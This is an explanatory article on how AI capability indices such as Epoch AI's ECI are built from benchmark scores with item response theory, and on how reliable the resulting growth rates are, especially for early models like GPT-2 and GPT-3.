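# How reliable are growth rates measured with AI capability indices?

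## What is a capability index, and how does it yield a growth rate?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. A capability index combines the scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. It is mainly used to put models released years apart, such as in 2023 and 2026, on the same scale, because a single benchmark rarely stays informative for more than a few years. The growth rate is the rise in capability per year on that scale, usually among the best models at each date.

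The two indices that come up most often are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, and the Intelligence Index, published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, instead measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. The growth rate measured with a capability index depends both on how fast AI improves and on many decisions about data and statistics. Most of these decisions are easiest to see by building an index from its parts.

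### Why a single benchmark runs out

A benchmark separates two models well only if they get some of its tasks right and some wrong. It separates them poorly at the floor, where every model scores close to zero or to what random guessing would get, and at saturation, where the best models all score near the maximum. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*.

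The scores behind that estimate show how abruptly models can go from failing nearly all of a test to solving nearly all of it. GSM8K is a set of school word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME is a set of competition problems for strong high-school students. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores 92% on the school problems and 1% on the competition problems, so the first test was already almost too easy to be informative and the second was still too hard. On the competition problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 7%, o1 (December 2024) scores 73% and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 91%. A chart of that test alone would show almost no movement for more than a year, then a jump, then little room for further gains. It would also hide differences between the models on the flat stretch. Meta's small Llama 3-8B scores 1%, the same as GPT-4, but the ECI puts it about nine points lower.

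Test designers cannot easily get around this. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates why with a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions. If the questions are about equally hard, the test is precise, but only for models near that level. Varying the difficulty widely makes the test useful for a much wider range of models, but the results are noisier because few questions bear on any one level. More questions help in both cases but require more resources. The practical alternative is to combine many tests of different difficulty, using each in the range where it works.

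### Averaging the scores, or fitting them together

The simplest way to combine tests is to average them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category counts for 25%, and the firm uses judgement to set the weights within each category. In coding, for example, a test of changes to open-source software counts for 15% of the index and a test of work in a computer terminal for 10%. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* gives Mistral Large 4's category scores: 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general. Their mean is 26.05, and the model's official overall score is 26.0.

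Anyone can check a number like that by hand. The firm also tests all models under the same conditions, which removes one common source of spurious differences. But it has to run every model on every test, and no fixed set of tests covers the whole period. GPT-4 would score near the bottom on most of the nine current tests, and the current leaders would all score near the top on the tests from 2023. Once the firm changes the set, a total of 40 no longer represents the same level of capability.

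The ECI can compare models that took different tests. It estimates how hard each benchmark is relative to the others from the results of models that took more than one, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains, so no one sets the difficulties by hand. A model gets more credit for doing well on harder benchmarks.

The idea comes from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing. IRT relates a trait that can't be observed directly, such as mathematical ability, to people's answers to questions. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes its purpose as finding each person's position on a hidden continuum. IRT estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. It can then compare two students who took different exams, as long as the exams share some questions or some other students took both.

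*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) adapted IRT to AI models, and its method underlies the ECI. Classical IRT uses the result on every question, but for many benchmarks only the overall score is public, so the paper treats each benchmark as one question with a percentage for an answer. This let it include far more benchmarks than earlier applications of IRT to language models. As the paper notes, it also means that splitting a benchmark arbitrarily into two halves of similar difficulty would make the same questions count roughly twice.

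### How the ECI turns scores into capabilities

Raw scores need to be corrected for guessing, since a model that guesses blindly on four-option questions gets 25%. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes rescaling such benchmarks so that guessing scores zero. The corrected score is (s − g)/(1 − g), where s is the raw score and g is the guessing rate, so a raw 70% on a four-option test becomes 60%. Faulty questions call for a similar correction, because they lower the highest score a model can reach. In the first version of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, 43% of the problems in the main tiers turned out to have errors. A flawless model could therefore reach only 57%, so GPT-5's raw score of 27% becomes about 47%.

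The same model often has several scores on one benchmark, because testers ran it with more or less thinking time or through different providers. Epoch AI keeps the highest score to capture the upper end of what the model can do. It then drops models with fewer than four benchmark scores, since an estimate from so few would be very uncertain, and models released before 2023, for which data are sparse. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now also requires at least four of a model's scores to be between 10% and 90%, the range where scores are most informative.

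What remains goes into one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty in the same units. α is the benchmark's discrimination, which sets how steeply its score rises with capability. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Statisticians call a curve in this role a link function. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Far above that point the curve flattens towards 100% (saturation), and far below it the curve flattens towards zero (the floor).

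Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can still behave differently. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 ECI points.

| | WeirdML (α = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
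| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row follows from the equation, because a rise from 20% to 80% takes 2 ln 4/α points, or roughly 2.8/α. ARC-AGI separates neighbouring models more sharply than WeirdML but saturates sooner.

The logistic curve is an assumption, but it matters fairly little in the middle of the range. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted their data about equally well (an R², the share of variance explained, of 0.868 against 0.864).

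Fitting the equation means finding the values of C, D and α that reproduce the known scores as closely as possible. In the 2025 paper, the computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every α at 1. It then adjusts all the values at once to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four fifths were missing, and the method has to estimate C, D and α without them.

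Suppose, for example, that there are two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, and three models. The oldest model has taken only Easy, the newest has taken only Hard, and the one released between them has taken both. Let Easy have difficulty 0, and let α be 1 for both benchmarks.

| Model | Score on Easy | Score on Hard | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | – | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | – | 73% | 4 |

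The equation can be rearranged to estimate capability from a score: C − D = ln(s/(1 − s))/α. Old scores 50% on Easy, so its capability equals Easy's difficulty, which is 0. Middle scores 88% on Easy, which puts it 2 units above Easy, at 2. Middle scores only 27% on Hard, which puts Hard 1 unit above Middle, at 3. New scores 73% on Hard, which puts it 1 unit above Hard, at 4. Old and New took no test in common, but the equation places them 4 units apart and predicts that New would score 98% on Easy and Old 5% on Hard.

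This result depends heavily on Middle, the only model linking the two tests. If α for Hard were 2 instead of 1, the same scores would put Hard at 2.5 and New at 3, shrinking the distance between Old and New by a quarter. The data can't determine α with only one linking model, because that takes several models of different capability on the same test. If Middle had scored 95% on Easy rather than 88%, its capability would rise from 2 to 2.9, and Hard and New would move up with it, even though New never took Easy. The same seven-point increase in the middle of the range, from 50% to 57%, would add less than 0.3. In the real data a model has about seven scores on average, so no single link matters this much, but scores still affect other estimates in the same way.

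### Fixing the zero and the unit

The example used a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1 for Easy without stating this assumption. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because the scores alone do not determine a unique answer. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each difference C − D unchanged, and therefore every predicted score. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving every α also leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because the product α(C − D) stays the same. Infinitely many sets of values therefore fit the scores equally well, which statisticians describe by saying that the model is not identified.

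The remedy is to fix two values, called anchors, by convention, much as the Celsius scale once took its zero and its unit from the freezing and boiling points of water. Ho and colleagues chose WinoGrande, a common-sense test in which a model has to work out what an ambiguous word refers to, and set its difficulty to 0 and its α to 1. On the resulting scale, which they measure in "capability units", the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

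The ECI instead uses two models as anchors, with Epoch AI stretching and shifting the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Both anchor scores are therefore exact, and the error range around any other model describes its position relative to those two. Because the anchor scores are arbitrary, so is the size of a growth rate in ECI points. A rate of 14 points a year would be 28 if the anchors were set at 130 and 170. The ratio between two growth rates does not depend on the anchor scores, so a trend that doubles in steepness on one of these scales also doubles on the other.

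Since November 2026, Epoch AI has fitted the index with a Bayesian method instead of finding a single best fit (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The new method gives a range of plausible values for each model and a probability that one model is more capable than another. The switch moved scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The method cannot handle benchmark scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. The results depend on that replacement (Tim H, 2026, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*).

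After the switch, the index still rests on a more basic assumption, that one number can describe what a model is able to do. Ho and colleagues say that it cannot, but defend the simplification by its results. The equation accounts for about 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and about 71% on those with more than 25. The remaining errors are systematic. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test of recognising places from images, where Google's Gemini models do better than predicted. Specialisation still appears at the frontier. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's model scored 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone and 164 on software benchmarks alone when it came out. Six points is nearly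 half a year of progress at recent rates, so any one model's score depends a good deal on the mix of benchmarks.

### From capabilities to a growth rate

The fit doesn't use dates or the amount of computing power that went into a model. So if capability rises steadily over time, the equation did not impose that pattern, which is one of the better reasons to take the trend seriously.

To measure the trend, Ho and colleagues compared the models' estimated capabilities with their release dates, keeping only the frontier models, those with the highest estimated capability when they came out. This restriction matters because companies also release small, cheap models. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano on the same day in August 2025, and their ECI scores differ by almost nine points. A line fitted to all models would reflect both the progress of the best systems and the changing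 supply of cheap ones.

The paper fits a straight line to the frontier models from 2023 onwards. The line rises by 0.55 capability units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A year's growth is about the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). The data run to 17 November 2025, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI's summary of the paper. The slope depends on all the models that set a record in that period. A line drawn only from GPT-4 (1.60 in March 2023) to GPT-5 would rise by 0.44 units a year.

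The paper's capability units can be converted to ECI points using the two models that anchor the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. These models are 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit is about 24 points. The growth rate of 0.55 units a year is then about 13 ECI points a year, with an interval of about 11 to 16. The conversion is only approximate because the two scales come from different fits. The current ECI draws on 59 benchmarks, and the statistics have changed. One can check how much the fits differ by comparing models that appear in both, using the ECI scores that Epoch AI published with data from September 2026.

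| Model | Capability units (2025 paper) | Converted to ECI points | ECI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 120.2 | 119.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 140.7 | 143.0 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 |

Most of these agree to within a point and a half, and Claude Opus 4 is off by a little over two. That is close enough to estimate a growth rate over several years, but not to compare two models released a few months apart.

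Epoch AI has also fitted trends directly in ECI points, separately for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and for other models. The frontier of reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, while the frontier of other models rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The converted figure of 13 comes from a single trend fitted to both kinds of model over a different period, so its closeness to 14 is partly a coincidence.

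These rates also explain why benchmarks saturate so fast. At 13 index points a year, frontier models take about one year to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and a little over two and a half years on WeirdML, which agrees well with the usual benchmark lifetime of one to three years.

Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record ECI score of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. The trend Epoch AI had fitted two months earlier predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174, so the new score was at the top of the interval. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed within days. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) refers to two models at the top of the ECI, evidently the two in its title, and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis,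 2026) ranks the same pair first and second using a different method. Two indices can agree on which model leads without providing a common measure of the size of its lead.

Published scores also change. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points in the first analysis by Lee and 169 in the later account by Bogaart and colleagues, a difference of almost a quarter of a year's growth. Epoch AI fits all models jointly, so new results can shift a model's score even when its own data have not changed.

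Calculating a growth rate therefore involves many choices. Researchers decide which benchmarks to include and how to correct their scores, and which of a model's results to keep and how many it needs. They choose the curve that links capability to score, how to fit it and where to put the anchors. They also decide which models count as the frontier and when the series begins, and they judge that a straight line describes the series fairly.

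## Why do estimates for GPT-2 and GPT-3 swing so widely?

Starting a trend in 2019 instead of 2023 adds the models with the poorest data. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3, a much larger model of the same kind, in May 2020. Neither could do much on most of the tests in use today, so any growth rate that starts with them depends on capability estimates with very large errors.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows the size of such errors. It extends the ECI to some models from before 2023, including a few comparable to GPT-2 but not GPT-2 itself.

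| Model | Release | ECI | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 | 18 |
| InstructGPT 175B | January 2022 | 104.6 | 80.0 to 111.7 | 32 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | April 2022 | 87.4 | 63.9 to 99.6 | 36 |
| OPT-1.3B | May 2022 | 50.3 | 10.2 to 119.3 | 109 |

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions. The nearest stand-in for GPT-2 is OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta with 1.3 billion parameters, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. OPT-1.3B's interval runs from 40 points below its own estimate to slightly above the estimate for GPT-3.5 (118.6), the family behind the first ChatGPT. At 13 points a year, the interval spans more than eight years of progress.

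The widest intervals belong to weak models, which tend to have few scores. GPT-2 is weak and has few scores. Age alone doesn't explain the wide intervals, because DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, a small programming model from November 2023, has an interval from 5 to 73.

### Few scores per model

A capability estimate combines a model's scores, much like an average. If the errors in the scores are independent, the estimate's error shrinks with the square root of the number of scores, so a model with four scores has about twice the error of a model with sixteen. When Ho and colleagues included models with fewer scores in the fit, most estimates stayed similar, but more models came out much stronger or weaker than expected.

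The clearest measurement of this effect comes from Zhu (2026), *The Price of Intelligence*, which fitted a capability scale to 4,605 scores from 782 models to track the cost of AI services at constant quality. The median standard error falls from 0.187 in the least capable fifth of the models to 0.084 in the most capable fifth, which amounts to about five times as much information about the strongest models. Zhu had expected the best models to have the largest errors because they saturate so many tests. Most of the pattern arises because developers and leaderboards run frontier models on many more benchmarks. Accounting for the number of scores raises the explained share of the variation in these errors from 13% to 69%.

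The sparsely tested older models therefore have the least certain estimates. Models from 2024 have twice the median error of models from 2026 (0.197 against 0.097), and GPT-2 is five years older than the 2024 models. This does not show that saturation is harmless, because Zhu's equation treats a score near 0% or 100% as no less informative than a score in the middle. It captures the effect of having few scores, but not of having uninformative ones.

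### Few tests in common with later models

Only four of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list with release dates existed when OpenAI announced GPT-2, and ten existed when GPT-3 came out. Testers could run GPT-2 on newer benchmarks, but most of the results would be useless. Ho and colleagues point out, for example, that GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor GPT would both score 0% on FrontierMath.

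Newer models, in turn, are rarely tested on old benchmarks. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a project of the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds human test-takers to the index and splits capability into four skills. In its data, eight older question-answering benchmarks have no scores from models released after mid-2024. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Human ability tests have far more data. Gregory Lewis notes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the question bank for such a test may hold hundreds of questions, each tried on thousands of people.

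With so little overlap, the fit has to estimate the distance from GPT-2 to GPT-5 by adding up several shorter distances, as it did for the three models in the earlier example with an easy and a hard test. Each shorter distance adds its own error. If there are four, each with an independent error of 0.2 capability units, the total error is 0.4 units.

The way the ECI sets its unit makes these errors larger. It fixes the distance between its two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 20 points and scales every other distance to match. A model at 80 points is 50 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or two and a half times the distance between the anchors. If the fit underestimates the distance between the anchors by 10%, the model's score will be about five or six points too low, even if the fit correctly estimates its distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet before rescaling. The same error lowers the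 scores of all the early models, with the largest effect on the weakest.

Sparse data can also fit more than one solution. When the Policy Lab ran its four-skill model ten times, four of the runs reached a different solution that described the scores equally well. The two solutions agree about the frontier but differ on how well 18 older or small models carry out long tasks. In the second solution, nine models from 2022 and 2023 rate higher on this skill, and nine small models from 2023 and 2024 rate lower. The four-skill model is more prone to this problem than the ECI because it has more to estimate. Still, the disagreement affects only human test-takers and the kind of model that starts a long trend.

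### Scores near chance

A model that scores close to chance is hard to place even if it has taken many tests. The reason is that the logistic curve is nearly flat there. If p is the expected score, the steepness of the curve at that point is

dp/dC = α p(1 − p)

Dividing a small error in the score by this steepness converts it into an error in capability:

error in capability ≈ error in score ÷ (α p(1 − p))

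The term p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a score of 50% but only 0.0475 at 5% or 95%, so the same error in the score shifts the estimate about five times as much at either extreme. *A benchmark is a sensor* provides a numerical check at 95%. The essay's simplified model infers an ECI from a single score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, with an error of 0.75 points at a score of 50% and 4 points at 95%, which is about the ratio the formula predicts.

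Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with two options each and an α of 1. WinoGrande, which sets the unit in the 2025 paper, is a test of this kind. A model with a chance-corrected score of 5% gets 52.5% of the questions right, since guessing alone gets 50%. The standard error of the raw score is √(0.525 × 0.475 ÷ 1,000), or 1.58 percentage points. Correcting for guessing doubles it to 3.16 points, because the correction divides by 1 − g, which is 0.5 here. Dividing 0.0316 by 0.0475, the slope of the score curve at 5%, gives an error of about 0.67 capability units. At 0.55 units a year, that is about 1.2 years of progress.

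| Corrected score | Raw score | Error in corrected score | Error in capability | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.5% | 3.2 points | 0.67 units | 14.5 months |
| 10% | 55.0% | 3.1 points | 0.35 units | 7.6 months |
| 25% | 62.5% | 3.1 points | 0.16 units | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 75.0% | 2.7 points | 0.11 units | 2.4 months |

The error in the score hardly changes from row to row, but near the floor each point of score represents a much larger difference in capability. Guessing adds considerably to the error in estimated capability. On a test of 1,000 open-answer questions, where guessing earns no points, the capability estimate for a model scoring 5% would have an error of only about 0.15 units.

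The formula is approximate near the floor because it treats the curve as straight over the width of the error. In the exact equation, a score one standard error above 5% (8.2%) puts the model 0.52 units higher, while a score one standard error below (1.8%) puts it 1.03 units lower. Two standard errors below 5% is worse than guessing, which no finite capability corresponds to. A near-chance score can therefore limit how strong an early model was, but it provides very little information about how weak the model was. Several early intervals in the ECI are lopsided in this way. InstructGPT's extends 25 points down and 7 up, although OPT-1.3B's extends further up than down.

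The estimated uncertainty for these models also depends on how much noise is assumed in their scores. In Epoch AI's current method, the noise shrinks in proportion to √(p(1 − p)) as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. With that assumption, the error in capability at 5% is 2.3 times the error at 50%, compared with six times in the table. This is reasonable for questions with open answers, where a model that knows nothing reliably scores zero. It understates the noise for questions with two options, because a model that knows nothing still gets some right by luck, and that luck varies. Epoch AI's requirement of four scores between 10% and 90% helps, since the error at 10% is about half the error at 5%, but a model that meets the requirement also keeps its near-chance scores.

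### Different test set-ups

Besides chance and missing data, differences in how testers ran the models can also cause errors. For example, testers used different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. Ho and colleagues note that the scores they took from outside sources were generally not produced with the same set-up for every model.

This affects old models more than new ones because their scores come from different sources. Epoch AI runs current tests itself, collects the scores, or takes them from public leaderboards, but it relies on scores from the models' developers for HellaSwag, LAMBADA, TriviaQA, WinoGrande and most other tests from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 period. Zhu similarly found that developers reported 40% of the scores on the ten benchmarks that connect older and newer models, compared with 19% on the rest. According to Zhu, no later public record can replace those early scores.

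A difference in set-up also has a larger effect near the floor. Suppose a better prompt adds five percentage points to a corrected score, on a test with an α of 1. Going from 50% to 55% raises the capability estimate by 0.20 units, or about four months of progress. Going from 5% to 10% raises it by 0.75 units, or 16 months, so the estimate for GPT-2 could shift by more than a year of progress depending on whether someone tried a second prompt.

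Keeping only each model's highest score may consistently inflate the growth rate. If five runs differ only by chance, the best is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above their mean. Recent models often have scores from several settings, while an old model may have only one, so keeping the highest can widen the gap between them. But some of the extra runs give the model more time to think, and in those cases the higher score reflects a real ability.

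Artificial Analysis tests models under uniform conditions, but its site labelled some scores, especially for older models, as "Estimate (independent evaluation forthcoming)" without making clear how it had arrived at them. YafahEdelman, a forum commenter who works on the ECI, objected to a trend analysis that used such scores, because the early part of its trend lines came from an unknown source.

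### What an error does to the growth rate

The simplest growth rate is the difference between two models' capabilities divided by the time between them. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are about 1.3 years apart, so moving GPT-2's estimate by 0.5 units changes the rate by 0.5 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.38 units a year. That is more than two thirds of the 0.55 units a year measured since 2023, even though a 0.5-unit shift is smaller than the error of the single near-chance test in the table. If both models have independent errors of 0.5 units, the error in the rate is about 0.54 units a year, nearly as large as the rate measured since 2023.

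The growth rate also depends on which release date is used for GPT-2, because OpenAI released the model in stages. Epoch AI dates the full-size version to 5 November 2019, only 0.56 years before GPT-3. With that date, the same shift of 0.5 units changes the rate by 0.89 units a year.

A line fitted to many models is more stable, but models at the ends of the period have the most influence on it. For an ordinary least-squares fit, moving one model's capability by δ changes the slope by

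δ(t − t̄) ÷ Σ(tⱼ − t̄)²

where t is the model's release date, t̄ is the average release date and the sum runs over all the models. A model near the average date has almost no influence. One released years earlier has a lot.

Suppose a series contains GPT-2, GPT-3 and eight later frontier models released half a year apart from early 2022 to mid-2025. Lowering GPT-2's score by 0.5 units makes the fitted line steeper by 0.05 units a year, and lowering both GPT-2's and GPT-3's scores by 0.5 units makes it steeper by 0.09. Changing the early-2023 model's score by the same amount changes the slope by less than 0.001.

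The last case is realistic because the two models share many old tests. If the fit puts those tests too high on the scale, it puts both models too high. The rate between GPT-2 and GPT-3 then barely changes, since the shared error cancels, but the long-run rate comes out too low. Independent errors can instead badly distort the rate between the two models while leaving the long-run rate largely unchanged. How much the uncertainty about GPT-2 matters therefore depends on which growth rate one wants to know.

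### Adding the early models to the fit

In an appendix, Ho and colleagues tested how much the early data matter by adding about 100 scores from the handful of models released between 2019 and 2022 and fitting everything again. The growth rate fell from 0.55 units a year to 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.46), or from about 13 ECI points a year to about 10.

The difference grows when the trend is extended into the future. With the longer series, the paper's forecast of frontier capability three years ahead falls from about 4.5 units to about 3.8, a gap of more than a year's progress at either rate. A forecast made in September 2024 from the series that starts in 2023 would have underestimated the following year's progress, and one made from the longer series would have underestimated it by more.

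The new rate is not necessarily more accurate, even though its interval is narrower than the one for the series from 2023. A longer period gives a more precise slope if the points are in the right place, but the scatter of the points around the line can't reveal an error that all the early ones share. A hundred sparse scores are not enough to tell whether the rate is lower because progress was slower before 2023, because the fit overestimates the early models, or both.

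The refit also produced a larger gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 (about 1.0 units) than between GPT-3 and GPT-4 (about 0.6), although many users felt that GPT-5 was the smaller advance. The estimates were 1.01 units for GPT-3, 1.62 for GPT-4 and 2.61 for GPT-5.

The reliability of this comparison depends mostly on the estimate for GPT-3. If it were 0.38 units lower, the two jumps would be equal, and that difference is well within the range of error for a model with several scores near chance. The paper also uses "GPT-3" to mean text-davinci-001, a later version trained to follow instructions, rather than the original 2020 model. If the original was weaker, the jump from it to GPT-4 was larger than 0.6 units.

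The label also affects the growth rate. A rise of 0.61 units between May 2020 and March 2023 is 0.22 units a year. If the same rise is measured from January 2022, the date Epoch AI gives for the closely related InstructGPT, the rate is 0.54 units a year. Combining the later model's capability with the earlier model's date therefore makes progress before GPT-4 look less than half as fast as it may have been.

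In Epoch AI's own extended version of the ECI, fitted soon afterwards, the two jumps are much closer in size, at 21 points from InstructGPT to GPT-4 and 24 from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If only InstructGPT's score varies within its interval, the first jump could be anywhere from 14 to 46 points. The claim that the later jump was nearly twice as large therefore depends on the fit, and the data don't firmly establish which jump was larger.

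Ho and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflict with users' impressions. The first is that more notable models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including GPT-4o and o3, so people may have got used to the improvement in small steps. The second is that the estimates for the early models may be unreliable because the data are sparse. Lewis suggests another explanation for the faster rise in the later period: benchmarks from 2024 onwards discriminate about 1.5 times more sharply on average and favour reasoning models, which may make recent gains look larger on the scale. The extended fit supports the sparse-data explanation, since a different selection of scores removed most of the gap between the two jumps, but it doesn't rule out the others.

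### Published values for GPT-2

The published ECI starts in 2023, so it excludes GPT-2 and GPT-3. Epoch AI's team told a reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that the only obstacle to including older models was sparse data, because noisy estimates could mislead people. The team hoped to collect more scores.

The extended analysis goes back only to December 2021. Epoch AI lowered its minimum from four scores to three for pre-2023 models, but this still produced only two data points for 2019 and 2020, so it left those years out. Adding the remaining older models had little effect on the newer ones. The largest change in rank was Claude 3 Haiku's, from 97th to 102nd. Poor early data mostly affect the early end of the series, which is a problem for measuring a trend from GPT-2 but much less of one for comparing recent models.

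Other tests can measure a model of GPT-2's strength, and people still use them. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who gives GPT-2's score on CORE, a composite of 22 evaluations, as 0.2565. Karpathy uses that score as a target for cheap training runs and can now beat it in about three hours for $73 of computing. If CORE were a single benchmark, a score of 26% would be well above the floor, with p(1 − p) about four times as large as at 5%.

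METR estimates GPT-2's time horizon at 0.04 minutes, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.13. A formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to newer models would convert this to about 0.37 capability units, with an upper bound of 0.69 and no lower bound. GPT-2 is far outside the range of models used to fit the formula, so the converted figure is little more than a guess.

These values can't confirm or contradict one another. CORE is a composite score and the time horizon is a length of time, and neither can be converted to ECI points without models close to GPT-2 in strength that have scores on both scales. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* recommends running the old question-answering tests on today's frontier models. That would fill gaps in the data, but those models would probably score near the maximum, where the error formula gives the same large errors as near the floor. Testing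 the models in between, such as the openly available ones from 2022 and 2023, on both old and new benchmarks would help more with the link to GPT-2, because they would get some questions right and some wrong on both.

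## How much does the trend change with the choice of benchmarks?

For models from 2023 onwards, the growth rate doesn't depend much on any small group of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues left out a random part of their benchmarks, fitted everything again and measured how fast the frontier rose, repeating this 100 times. The median rate was 0.54 capability units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64, or about 10 to 15 ECI points a year. Adding the models from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42, a larger change than almost any of the random omissions caused.

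Changing the anchor benchmark or the number of scores a model needs also made little difference. The anchor result is only weak evidence that the trend is stable, though, because a new anchor just shifts and stretches the scale. After the estimates are converted to the same unit, any remaining differences would come mainly from a small penalty on extreme values in the fit, because the size of that penalty depends on the unit.

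### What random dropping misses

Randomly dropping benchmarks and refitting the trend measures how much the growth rate depends on which benchmarks happened to be in the collection, but it can't reveal a bias that most of them share. If 70% of the tests in a pool reward mathematical reasoning, about 70% of the tests in a random half of the pool usually will too, so the refits share the same bias and give similar rates. Similarly, resampling the people who answered a telephone poll provides no information about people without a phone.

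The benchmarks probably share some bias. Ho and colleagues say that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, often lack realism and cover only part of the work that has economic value. Epoch AI also favours benchmarks that are popular with researchers and not yet saturated. If AI improves more slowly at the kinds of work that benchmarks leave out, all 100 rates are too high as measures of general progress, and the interval from 0.43 to 0.64 doesn't account for that error.

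### Benchmarks that developers optimise for

Developers may train their models specifically for well-known benchmarks, or publish only favorable scores. The index would then rise faster than the models' general ability. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing "optimized-for" benchmarks with the rest. They counted a benchmark as optimized-for if at least one of eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had publicly reported a score on it. Of the 41 benchmarks they classified, 26 met this definition.

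The unreported benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so the comparison used only benchmarks created in 2024 or later. That left nine optimised-for benchmarks, which the researchers compared with the ten others that had the most scores. They estimated each model's capability separately from each group. Because the two estimates need a common scale, one benchmark has to belong to both groups as an anchor, and the researchers tried each benchmark in this role. (The paper gives the number of anchors as 19 in one place and 20 in another.)

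On average, models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the optimised-for benchmarks. The paper calls this a sixth of a year of progress, but at 0.55 units a year it is a little over a fifth, or about two and a half months. To test whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers also split the benchmarks randomly into two groups, 100 times for each anchor. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 across anchors, so the difference is not statistically significant.

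With so few benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a real effect. Its definition of optimisation is also crude, because developers can train on problems that resemble a benchmark without reporting a score, and can report scores on benchmarks they didn't train for. The test also compares levels of capability, while a growth rate depends on how those levels change. A constant advantage of 0.12 units would not affect the growth rate, but one that grew from zero to 0.12 over two years would add 0.06 units a year on the optimised-for benchmarks, about a tenth of the measured growth.

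Keeping test questions secret makes this kind of optimisation harder. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis doubled the share of its index that relies on private test material, to 40%.

### Hidden weights

Some benchmarks count for more than others in the ECI, even though no one sets their weights. For example, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, because each model's results on those questions then add two squared errors to the fit instead of one.

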